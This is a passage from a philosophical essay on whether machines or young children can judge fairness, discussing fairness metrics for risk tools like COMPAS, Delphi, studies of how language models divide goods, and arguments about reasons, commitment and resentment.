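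Rawls's conditions rule out the judgements of the biggest children, who gain from the arrangement, but the smallest children agree with them and have nothing to gain. What Rawls later called wide reflective equilibrium helps more, because people also test their principles against alternative theories and their other convictions. A teacher could ask the biggest child in the class whether an older class may take his stickers. She could also ask why being big should earn a child extra for picking up litter when having red hair does not. If the children think that different treatment usually needs a reason, they already have grounds to criticise their own custom. Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learners changed in a similar way when growing fond of one outsider led them to give more weight to all outsiders.

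We can imagine children who would answer every such question in favour of size and hand over their own stickers to anyone bigger without complaint. Reflective equilibrium can't correct them, since they have no conviction that conflicts with the custom. I don't think a defender should deny this. She can reply that children who reason as well as they can from their convictions may be justified and still be mistaken, whereas the warrant claim implies that they aren't mistaken. She can also doubt whether any such community has existed. Many enslaved people thought slavery unjust, so judgements in societies with slavery were never uniform, although the written record often made them look so. In practice, the problem is often that the judgements collected leave some people out.

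Cooley and Killen come close to a test with real children in *Children's Evaluations of Resource Allocation in the Context of Group Norms*. They told 73 American children aged three and a half to six that a group in one classroom always kept eight of ten new blocks and gave two to another classroom. One member, George, wanted to give each room five. Of the children, 84.9 per cent thought that what he wanted was okay, and they mostly gave fairness as the reason. If they had simply turned what a group does into what its members should do, they would have disapproved of George, as other children disapproved of the unusual Hibble. It made no difference whether George belonged to their own classroom or the other one. The five- and six-year-olds approved of him as much as the younger children did, but were less confident that his group would like him. They could evidently distinguish what a group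 accepts from what they themselves thought was right.

This is good evidence that young children don't treat every custom as a standard, and it fits Turiel's finding that they think hitting is wrong even if a school permits it. It doesn't show that children could criticise an unjust custom if they had known nothing else. They heard about the 8:2 rule in a short story, and they attended a university preschool where adults had presumably been telling them to share for years. They may have been judging the story's rule by examples from their own community. Researchers can't ethically test what children could do without better examples, because they would have to raise them among unjust ones.

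*(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee* (Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito, 2023) raises the same problem for machines, asking how a system that has learned only from an unjust status quo could act justly. It recommends educating machines as we educate children, by choosing what they learn from and keeping harmful examples away. This may well improve the machines' behaviour, but whoever chooses the examples must already be able to tell good ones from bad.

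### The case against learning values from behaviour alone

Kim and colleagues turned this difficulty into a general argument about machines, and published a developed version in 2021 as *Taking Principles Seriously*. They begin with an ambiguity in the word "values", which can refer to what people in fact want or approve of, or to what is right. Some designers use inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. Kim and colleagues argue that no such method can yield ethical principles by itself:

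1. Watching people yields only facts about what they do, want or believe.
2. No "ought" follows from such facts without a normative premise.
3. The premise that machines ought to copy the values they observe is unacceptable, because people often behave badly.
4. If designers show the machine only good behaviour, its norms come from the principles by which they chose the examples.
5. So machines need ethical principles that do not come from observation.

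Their example for the fourth step is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because those pedestrians did, but if it had trained on a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people. They find the same hidden choice in the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should save. If its designers leave race out of the questions so that the answers won't reflect racial prejudice, they are making an ethical decision themselves rather than learning it from the survey.

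A machine could at least keep what people do separate from what they approve of. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that stores how common an act is separately from whether it is permissible, so it can represent cheating as both frequent and forbidden. It learns what is common from sentences such as "people never eat on the bus" and what is permissible from sentences such as "you should not eat on the bus". This avoids treating whatever is common as right. But the system still relies on its teachers to tell it what is permissible, and they could be wrong. Models trained on biased verdicts repeat the bias for the same reason.

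Kim and colleagues also object to Michael and Susan Anderson's approach, which was to train a program on the judgements of professional ethicists. They argue that we can't know whether the ethicists are reliable until we have valid principles to check them against, and that once we have those principles we no longer need the ethicists. They add that ethicists often disagree and that their intuitions are much like everybody else's.

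Their own proposal starts from three principles (generalisation, maximising utility and respect for autonomy) and uses logic to derive the conditions an action must meet to be right. Observation then establishes whether the action meets them. The generalisation principle requires, roughly, that a person could still achieve her purpose if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Suppose that Ana plans to add litter from the bin to her pile to earn more stickers. Her plan works only because the teacher trusts the piles. If every child who wanted more stickers did this, the teacher would probably stop trusting them, and the plan would fail. We can find out whether the teacher would stop by observing teachers, but observation can't tell us that Ana's plan must pass the test.

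This division of labour is clear and deals well with cheating, but it gives less guidance on fair shares. The equal-split rule and the merit rule both seem to pass the generalisation test, because every class could follow either one. Maximising utility might favour one of them, but only because that rule does more good overall, which isn't the same as being fair. To choose between 4/4/4 and 6/4/2, Ana would still need judgements about cases like hers.

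The best reply to Kim and colleagues is to ask how they know their principles are right. They derive these principles from the logical structure of action. But if "people act for reasons" is a fact about people, "people ought to act only on reasons that everyone could share" doesn't follow from it without a further premise. Kim and colleagues then face the same gap as the designers they criticise. If the structure of action is normative from the start, they need a way to persuade someone who doesn't see this. The natural way would be to show her that the principles condemn cheating and slavery, which she already thinks wrong. That is reflective equilibrium, in which judgements about cases support the principles as well as the other way round.

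The demand for an independent check on the experts also looks too strict. The makers of the first thermometers had no way to know the true temperature. They compared thermometers with each other and with simple experiences such as ice melting, and corrected the readings that fitted worst. The judgements of ethicists, or of a class, might earn some trust in the same way, if somebody is prepared to throw out the bad ones. Kim and colleagues would answer that whether ice melts doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, while in ethics a judgement can only be compared with other judgements and with principles that people accept. That difference is real, and it means that a community whose judgements all err in the same direction has no obvious way to find out.

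## Attempts to compute fairness from data

Courts, banks and employers began using software to help decide whom to release, lend to or hire before anyone had shown how to derive an "ought" from an "is". Researchers have tried two ways of judging from data whether such decisions are fair. Some define fairness as a statistic, so that anyone with the records can calculate whether a system is fair. Others leave fairness undefined and train a machine to predict which acts and divisions of resources people will approve of.

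### One tool and two groups

The statistical approach became well known through COMPAS, a program that predicts how likely someone is to reoffend. Many American states and localities use it to help decide bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that the program did not use anyone's race, and that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which is one measure of equal treatment.

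An invented case with round numbers shows how both sides could be right about the figures. Two groups have 100 people each. In the first group 50 people go on to reoffend, and in the second 20 do. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in the second, 16 of them correctly. If "harmless" means that a person doesn't reoffend, the results are:

| Measure | First group | Second group |
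|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Harmless people the tool flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| People the tool flags | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Predictions that are right | 80 of 100 (80%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |

A defender of the tool can point out that 80 per cent of its flags are correct in each group, but harmless people in the first group can object that they are four times as likely to be flagged as harmless people in the second.

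The designers could not have avoided this just by being more careful. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, V the share of flags that are right, and T the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. In a group of N people, the tool makes pTN correct flags. If a share V of all its flags are correct, it makes pTN/V flags in total, and pTN(1 − V)/V of them are wrong. Dividing by the number of harmless people, (1 − p)N, gives the share of harmless people whom the tool flags, known as the false positive rate:

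false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × T

Both groups have V = 0.8 and T = 0.8. In the first, p is 0.5 and the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In the second, p is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. So if V and T are the same in two groups that reoffend at different rates, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

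Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016. The same year, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give each person a risk score instead of a flag. In their version, the conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

The court could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. Flagging 12 more harmless people in the second group would raise the rate there to 20 per cent, but then only half the flags in that group would be correct. Lowering the first group's rate to 5 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of its flags correct would mean flagging only 10 of its 50 reoffenders instead of 40.

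### Which equality matters

If the court collected records on two million people instead of 200, it would know all the percentages in the table more precisely. But the percentages are all correct descriptions of the same tool, not competing estimates of a single quantity called fairness. The disagreement is about which of them gives somebody grounds for complaint.

Other kinds of data would help more. If the court knew more about each person, the tool might make fewer mistakes. The conflict would disappear if it made none, but whether someone reoffends depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether he finds a job. Better records might also show that the figures of 50 and 20 are wrong. Courts record arrests and convictions rather than crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, its members will seem to reoffend more often than they do. Correcting this could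 narrow the gap between the groups, but the court would still have to choose if any gap remained.

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment doesn't settle the matter either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides can appeal to it. One side can say that two people are alike when neither will reoffend, so they should be equally likely to avoid a flag. The other can say that two people are alike when they have the same score, so they should be equally likely to reoffend. Aristotle's formula about equals had the same problem in the case of Ana and Cal.

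Brian Hedden (2021) surveyed eleven statistical measures and argued that most of them are not requirements of fairness. He imagined people who each carry a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor who reads the label and reports that chance. In one room, ten people have coins with a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and ten have coins with a 10 per cent chance. In another room, ten people have coins with a 60 per cent chance and ten have coins with a 40 per cent chance. The predictor flags anyone whose coin is more likely than not to land heads.

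On average, ten coins land heads in each room, and the predictor flags ten people in each. In the first room, nine of those flags are right, and one of the ten people whose coins land tails is flagged. In the second, six are right, and four of the ten people whose coins land tails are flagged. The rooms therefore differ both in how often a flag is right and in how often people whose coins land tails are flagged. Yet nobody seems to have a complaint, since the predictor had all the information there was and treated every coin the same way.

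Calibration within groups is the only measure that Hedden thinks fairness may require. If a tool gives people a score of 60 per cent, 60 per cent of them should turn out as predicted, whichever group they belong to. Without such calibration, Hedden argues, the same score would be stronger evidence about a member of one group than about a member of another. The predictor in the example passes this test.

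Lily Hu replied in 2025 that people belong to many groups at once, and that only a perfectly accurate tool could be calibrated for all of them. A flag that is right 80 per cent of the time for men and for women might be right 90 per cent for the young and 70 per cent for the old. This problem affects real tools, because their scores depend on what somebody decided to record, but not the coins, whose labels already give the true chances.

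The coin example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but not that a court may ignore them. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. In the table, the tool is right about 80 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second. If the first group is disadvantaged and a few more questions would have prevented some of the mistakes, its members have a complaint that the people with coins do not. This test seems more sensible, but it isn't purely statistical, because someone must decide who is disadvantaged and what would be unreasonable.

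Some complaints would remain even if every row of the table showed perfect equality. A person whom the tool flags may object that nobody can tell her why, and this objection doesn't depend on how other people fare. Fairness can also require treating people the same even when they are known to differ. Airports, for example, scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are far less likely than others to carry a weapon.

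Hedden's case is a counterexample to the statistical definitions, as the boy with the broken arm was to "share by pieces collected". People who consider it judge the predictor fair, and they give up the formula rather than the judgement. If a judgement about a case can be reason enough to reject a formula, could a machine learn from such judgements and do without a formula?

### Training a machine on verdicts

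The best-known attempt is Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they took a language model that had already learned to answer questions about everyday life and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements compiled from crowdsourced collections. They then tested it on situations from the same collection that it hadn't seen. Delphi agreed with the people who had supplied the judgements 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models, managed 60.2 per cent without the extra training. Both models are from an early generation, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

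Delphi could adjust its verdicts to small changes in a situation. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It classified throwing a ball as okay, but throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. No table of verdicts would contain every such variation, so Delphi had learned to generalise.

Delphi's results bear on the argument that an outsider could never learn to apply moral words as insiders do. Delphi belongs to no community, yet it extended people's verdicts to new cases quite well. The outsider in that argument, however, gets only non-moral descriptions. Delphi's cases came in ordinary English, with phrases such as "fake news" that already suggest a verdict, and its language model was trained on a great deal of text by people who approved and disapproved of things. Delphi therefore shows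 that a machine can learn to use moral words from people's language, but not whether it could do so from a neutral list of who did what.

Jiang and colleagues report pervasive biases and inconsistencies in Delphi. Members of the public found many of these by sending the online version over four million queries. When users asked the original version to compare kinds of people, it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. A test drawn from the same collection of judgements as the training data cannot detect a bias in that collection, because a biased answer counts as correct.

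Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning an account of what people think. Talat and colleagues replied that having a program return a verdict on any situation amounts to telling people what to think, and doing so inconsistently. They also objected that such research assumes a future in which applications must depend on automated moral judgements and the people affected have no part in making them.

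The first complaint is partly about wording. Delphi's designers could have made it report that "most of the people we asked would call this wrong" instead of giving the verdict "It's wrong." That change would not answer the complaint about leaving people out. If a school used Delphi to decide who gets the stickers, Cal would have nobody to argue with, however carefully the designers had worded its answers.

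Jiang and colleagues relate Delphi to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but acknowledge that it carries out only half of the method, building up from people's judgements without principles to correct them. Even that half is incomplete, because Rawls admitted only considered judgements, and a crowdsourced collection may include others. The journal version of the study, published in 2025, describes Delphi more modestly as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States, and lists limited cultural awareness among its failings.

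An older dataset called ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests justice more directly. The model has to decide whether an excuse for treating someone differently is reasonable. For example, a volunteer at a homeless shelter who used to give Jenny extra food has a reasonable excuse for stopping if Jenny has found a job and a flat, but not if Jenny says she is pregnant. The examples come in related groups of four, and a model scores only if it gets the whole group right, which would happen about 6 per cent of the time (1 in 16) by guessing. The best models of 2020 got about 60 per cent of the groups right, and fewer than 40 per cent in a harder set, although most people would find the examples easy. Much larger models have since replaced them.

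### How language models divide things

Judging excuses in a sentence is different from dividing things between people who want them. Consider an example from Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, with Ana and Ben as the recipients and toys as the goods. Ana values a kite at 45, a ball at 20 and a torch at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Four reasonable aims lead to four different divisions:

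| Division | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the kite, Ben the ball, nobody the torch | 45 | 40 | Neither would rather have the other's share |
| Ana gets the torch, Ben the kite, nobody the ball | 35 | 35 | Both get the same value |
| Ana gets the kite, Ben the ball and the torch | 45 | 65 | The child with less gets as much as possible |
| Ana gets the kite and the torch, Ben the ball | 80 | 40 | The total is as high as possible |

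The equal division is not free of envy, because Ana gets the torch but would prefer Ben's kite. It also leaves the ball unused, which may look wasteful.

Hosseini and Khanna gave problems of this kind to four language models from 2024 and asked each for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. They compared the answers with those of people in an experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe (2007). People often chose equal value for everyone, even when it meant leaving something unused. The models rarely did so unless the equal division had another advantage, such as freedom from envy. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of people gave the only perfectly equal answer. GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

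Another problem included 5 units of money. The obvious division gave three people goods they valued at 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brought everyone to 45. Of the human participants, 55.1 per cent found this solution, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's or Llama 3's.

When Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions instead of working one out, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked it. The models' explanations suggest that they often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which seldom produces equality, and made mistakes in comparing numbers. So for two of the four models, the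 trouble seems to have been in finding the equal division, rather than a weaker preference for equality. Experiments with Tsimane' children suggest that a child who can't count might have the same difficulty.

The models' answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people. Being listed first doesn't make Ana more deserving of a kite, so an answer that depends on the order can't reflect a settled view of what is fair.

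Newer models don't match people much better, at least when they judge their own share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 150 people who had each considered ten divisions of a pirates' treasure. In one example, the ten items are worth $236 to you in total, and you receive a trophy and a jacket together worth $73. You have to decide whether your share is acceptable. It is more than a quarter of the total value ($59), but you don't know how the other three pirates split the rest. The study put the same questions, in the same order, to language models.

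On questions with two possible answers, the models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. Larger models and those built for longer reasoning did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, scored 61 per cent, while the much smaller Phi-4 scored 67. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, where people also agreed most with each other.

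These percentages are hard to interpret because people disagree about such cases, so no model could match everyone. Suppose that three people in four accept a certain share. A model that always accepts it will agree with them 75 per cent of the time. One that copies the spread of opinion, accepting at random three times in four, will agree only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score higher by ignoring the minority. Han and colleagues also compared each model's most frequent answer with the most common human one. GPT-5.6-Terra's matched on 68 per cent of questions, so human disagreement doesn't explain all its differences from people.

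Some of those departures followed a pattern. The models were stricter than people and more inclined to call a share acceptable only if it left them with no reason to envy anyone. They were also far more likely than people to accept a swap that helped someone and hurt nobody, but almost never accepted one that helped another pirate at their own expense, which people sometimes did. Hosseini and Khanna's models had likewise produced envy-free divisions much more often than equal ones, though only Claude produced them more often than people did. If models give more weight to avoiding envy than to equality, that may explain why they looked tolerant of inequality in one study and demanding in the other.

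Han and colleagues tried to make two of the models answer more like people by training them on the human answers. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer, which the researchers call "imitation rather than alignment". They attribute this to the small size of the datasets. A larger dataset might well help, but it would still cover only part of what people call fair, because the experiment left out need and merit. In the treasure problems, for example, nobody had done more of the digging than anyone else.

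People can also condemn others for judgements they make themselves. Earlier experiments by Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji found that people condemn someone who uses group averages to guess, for instance, that a man is more likely than a woman to be a surgeon, though they make the same guess themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had 30 cents to share with either such a "Bayesian" or an "egalitarian", who considers the man and the woman equally likely to be a surgeon. The typical person gave the egalitarian 15 cents and the Bayesian nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave exactly those amounts every time, so, much like Han's retrained models, it reproduced the typical response but none of the variation around it. GPT-4o typically gave 15 cents to either. A machine that learned from what people condemn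 would therefore learn a different standard from one that learned from what they do.

### Learning generosity by watching

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns from what people do. The paper contrasts this method with Delphi's and compares it to the way a child absorbs the values of those around her. Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'".

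Three hundred American adults played a video game in which two cooks earn points by making onion soup. One cook had a much longer walk to the onions. The other could leave an onion on a bridge between their kitchens, but lost time and points by doing so. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and white players shared 0.14. Individuals varied a lot within each group, and the gap between the averages was less than half a standard deviation.

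The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning to each group's play. For each group, a program worked out which values for features of the game, such as "onions in the pot" or "the other cook has an onion", would make the players' moves sensible. The program trained on Latino players put a higher value on the other cook's having an onion. It still favoured sharing more than the other program did in six kitchens with new layouts, where merely copying the players' moves would have been little use.

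In the last test, the program received a regular income and at each step could give one unit of money to a poorer neighbour or keep what it had. The program trained on Latino players again gave more. But the researchers had specified by hand that "the other cook has an onion" was a case of "the other agent has the resource". Recognising such similarities is a large part of what Cal must learn to apply a rule about stickers to cake. The children in Rottman's study failed to make a similar connection between beavers' wood and prizes. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that future systems might learn such features for themselves.

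This is an impressive demonstration that a machine can learn a value from behaviour and apply it elsewhere. However, the value is generosity, and a program that simply aims to get onions to the other cook would give them to a cook with a shorter walk as readily as to one with a longer one. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the program may have learned some concern for fairness, because the helper had the easier kitchen. They could have tested this by changing who had the advantage and checking whether people, and then the program, shared less. The program would also have learned selfishness just as well from selfish players.

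Rajesh Rao, who led the research, expects the method to scale with more data from more cultures. That seems likely for simple values, but the study notes that realistic cases may have no clear right answer. In those cases, a group's average may describe hardly any of its members.

### The training set and the playground

Supporters of machine learning sometimes compare a training set to a childhood. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Alison Gopnik (2026), a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, describes the limits of present AI through three stories, one of which features a digital child. She argued earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that language models are "cultural technologies" like print and libraries, which give people access to what others have written. They are not individual agents as people are. Delphi fits this description, since anyone who consults it is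 in effect consulting the people whose judgements it learned from.

Children experiment as well as consult. According to New Savanna's *Alison Gopnik, a conversation with Tyler Cowen* (2026), Gopnik's central idea is that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and revising their beliefs. On the playground, Cal can hand out the stickers 5/4/3 to see who objects. Someone who only has records of the teacher's divisions, however many, can't find this out, because the teacher never tries that split. A machine could get this information if it were able to try things and observe how people respond, or if somebody recorded the results of children's own trials.

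When Cal hands out too little, Ben complains, Cal defends himself, and they have to find a way to carry on playing. In *AI Is the Ultra-Processed Food of Childhood*, Suskind writes that children grow through such friction with siblings and friends, and through making up afterwards. Delphi was trained on people's verdicts but not on disputes over its own judgements. Companies now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which provides some of this feedback, though a thumbs-down conveys less than Ben's complaint. Longer exchanges in which people reply to the machine's proposals would be closer to what Cal experiences. There is no obvious reason such data couldn't be collected, but the people replying would need some interest in the outcome for their objections to be like Ben's.

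Cal can also ask why, so he needs much less evidence. If he is choosing between 1,024 possible rules and each answer rules out half of those remaining, ten questions leave only one. A thousand days of equal work would not distinguish the equal-split rule from the merit rule, but the question "Would it be fair if Ana had done half the work?" would. A machine that can choose its questions has the same advantage, so this difference comes from how researchers train machines, not from an inherent limit of machines. The reasons people give in reply are also data, and a learner would learn more from verdicts with reasons than from verdicts alone, although the reasons may not be good.

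The loss is harder to supply to a program. When Ben gets too little, he goes without. In the test with money, Oliveira and colleagues subtracted a point from the program's reward whenever its balance fell to zero, so a designer can substitute a penalty for a loss. But in the onion game, people who had played a round in the worse kitchen and received help shared significantly more when they returned to the better one, while those who had received no help did not. The programs learned from records of how people played, without ever having been in need themselves.

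A description of the loss may be enough to predict what people will say. Han's models were less willing than people to give up treasure, although they had none to lose, so a machine can produce the behaviour of someone with a stake. With more records of children who went without, a machine could predict Ben's complaints very well. It would still have nothing of its own to complain about, but that matters only if judging a division unfair takes more than predicting people's verdict.

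## Whether judging is more than computing a verdict

Suppose three five-year-olds, Ana, Ben and Cal, have done the same amount of work. Their teacher gives Ana and Ben 5 stickers each and Cal 2, and Cal says "not fair!" A program given the same numbers also returns "unfair". According to the process claim, Cal and the program have done the same kind of thing, because each has turned inputs into a verdict. Critics accept that the program's answer is right but deny that it has judged anything. They disagree about what is missing. Some say the program lacks the right reasons, some that it has no commitment to the world it describes, and some that nobody can wrong it or hold it to account. Each requirement must also be tested on Cal, because one that he fails can't explain why children judge and machines don't.

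### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that there is a serious moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill in war. They gave two arguments, which also apply to milder decisions, such as sharing out stickers. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the simpler one, that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles. McDowell and Dancy give reasons to think that nobody can. The post replies that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write the list. This seems right, and networks like Churchland's don't need stated principles.

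The other argument would survive even if someone did write morality down. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, retells the two examples behind it. Racist Soldier fights in a just war and keeps to the rules, but he kills because he hates the enemy. Sociopathic Soldier is simply unmoved by killing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think it would be wrong to send either of them, and that a machine is like the sociopath because it doesn't act for moral reasons. One can adapt the argument to verdicts about fairness:

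1. To judge that a share is unfair, and not merely to say so, one must say it because of what makes the share unfair.
2. That means taking some fact, such as Cal's having done equal work, to be a reason.
3. Taking a fact to be a reason requires an attitude like belief, which no machine has.
4. So no machine judges that a share is unfair, even if its answers are always right.

People care about the reasons behind a division. Van Nood and Yeomans (2021), in *Fairness as Equal Concession*, note a possible objection that two decisions with the same result are not equally fair if one of them depends on an arbitrary rule. A teacher who gives three children four each because four is her lucky number hasn't treated them as fairly as one who does it because they did equal work.

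Cal may say "not fair!" because he worked as hard as Ben. But, like many young children, he may mind only that he got less. He would then resemble Racist Soldier, who gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Some children his age do better. The 5-year-olds who called a biased spinning wheel unfair were at least responding to the procedure.

Hardly any five-year-old could explain why equal work is a reason for equal shares. If the second premise requires such an explanation, few children of that age judge anything, which suggests that the requirement is too strong. If it requires only that the amount of work makes a regular difference to Cal's verdicts, Cal may well meet that requirement, but so might a machine. A defender could take a position in between and say that Cal believes he worked as hard as Ben, and minds, without having a theory about it. That seems a fair description of Cal,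 but the argument then depends on the claim that machines have no beliefs, which needs its own defence.

In a note, Madock says that, strictly speaking, machines will have reasons for their decisions, though these won't be human-like and will be hard to discover. This seems to confuse two senses of "reason". Something causes a kettle to switch off, but the kettle has no reason of its own for doing so. A system that keeps track of who did what work is a harder case, but pointing out that its outputs have causes doesn't settle whether it has reasons of its own.

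Other critics argue that results matter more than reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that does so only 5 per cent of the time. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, so it may be better to send a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons than people who will probably act for the right ones. These are good points about whether to use the machine, but someone can accept them and still deny that it judges, just as they can trust scales over a greengrocer's guess without thinking that the scales make judgements.

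### Reckoning and judgement

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He was disturbed that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that much of what people understand comes from living a human life among other people. He concluded that we ought not to hand some decisions to a computer, even if it could make them.

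Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar distinction in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the summary of his lecture *Reckoning and Judgment*, from the same year, he describes reckoning as the kind of calculation at which computers excel. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. He argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to it. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the barrier is the way algorithms engage with the world, rather than a shortage of computing power. If he is right, Downes is wrong to explain the gap by the number of neurons in a human brain, because more computing power would improve a machine's reckoning without giving it judgement.

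Applied to fairness, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge that a share is unfair, one must be committed to getting the facts about the share right, and not only to handling a record of it correctly.
2. Present systems handle records, and it doesn't matter to them whether the records match the world.
3. So present systems can reckon that a share is unfair, but they don't judge it.

Suppose on another day the teacher gives each child 4 stickers. Two of Cal's slip under his chair, and he says "not fair!" again. When somebody finds them, he will probably drop the complaint, because it was about the stickers. The program has the record 4/4/2, and it will keep returning "unfair" until somebody corrects the record.

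Engineers could narrow this difference by giving the program a camera and having it search the floor whenever the total is less than 12, so that it would correct its own record. Smith might answer that the program still wouldn't care whether it found the stickers. The philosopher John Haugeland made the same complaint when he wrote that computers don't give a damn. A machine can have commitment if commitment consists in checking and correcting, but if it consists in caring, the argument depends on whether machines can care, and we can't settle that by distinguishing reckoning from judgement.

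The definition also fits Cal badly. A five-year-old who is shouting about stickers isn't dispassionate and has hardly deliberated. The children in Boston who said they should share equally, but expected not to, weren't committed to acting responsibly. These cases don't fit because "judgement" has two uses. A person makes a judgement whenever she concludes that something is so, but she *has* judgement only if she usually reaches wise conclusions and acts on them. Cal makes judgements long before he has judgement in the second sense, and so might a machine. Smith's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to entrust to machines than for deciding whether a particular verdict is a judgement.

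Action alone can't be the difference between Cal's judgement and a program's verdict. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical", and someone might think that even the simplest one has to move the person who makes it. Cal's verdict is practical in this way, since he is already reaching for Ben's pile. But a program that controlled a sticker dispenser would act on its verdict too.

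### Resentment and accountability

If somebody treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. P. F. Strawson used this example in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) to introduce reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. He contrasted them with the "objective" attitude, in which we treat someone as a problem to manage or a patient to cure. Cal's "not fair!" expresses a reactive attitude. He thinks the teacher has wronged him, and he wants her to answer for it.

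Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms can't take part in such exchanges. In the philosophy of mind, zombies are imaginary creatures physically identical to people but with no experiences. Véliz regards algorithms as a functional kind of moral zombie. Her argument can be put like this:

1. Whatever cannot feel cannot value anything.
2. Whatever values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
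3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

According to Véliz, an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. She thinks that only someone who has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it, and that moral responsibility requires this understanding. Together with Strawson's account, this suggests that to judge something unfair, one must be able to be wronged, to resent it and to answer to others for one's own actions.

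Cal easily meets some of these conditions, since he has lost out, minds it and resents it. He is less clearly accountable. Strawson thought that young children are still becoming capable of attitudes like resentment and becoming proper objects of them, so parents have to shift between responding to a child and managing him. Cal doesn't judge yet if judging requires full accountability. But if it requires only the capacity to be wronged and to mind it, he does judge, and a program that feels nothing doesn't. This weaker condition separates children from machines better than Smith's definition or the demand for right reasons.

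But this idea explains complaints better than it explains verdicts. Ana has 5 stickers and has lost nothing, yet she can judge that Cal's share is unfair, and we would normally trust her verdict more than his because she has nothing to gain. The same problem arises for the theory of fairness that van Nood and Yeomans adopt from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. On this theory, an arrangement is fair when all participants have made an equal concession, as far as they can tell from their different points of view. A program with no preferences has nothing to concede, so it can't be one of the parties, but a referee isn't one of the parties either and can still judge whether the arrangement is fair.

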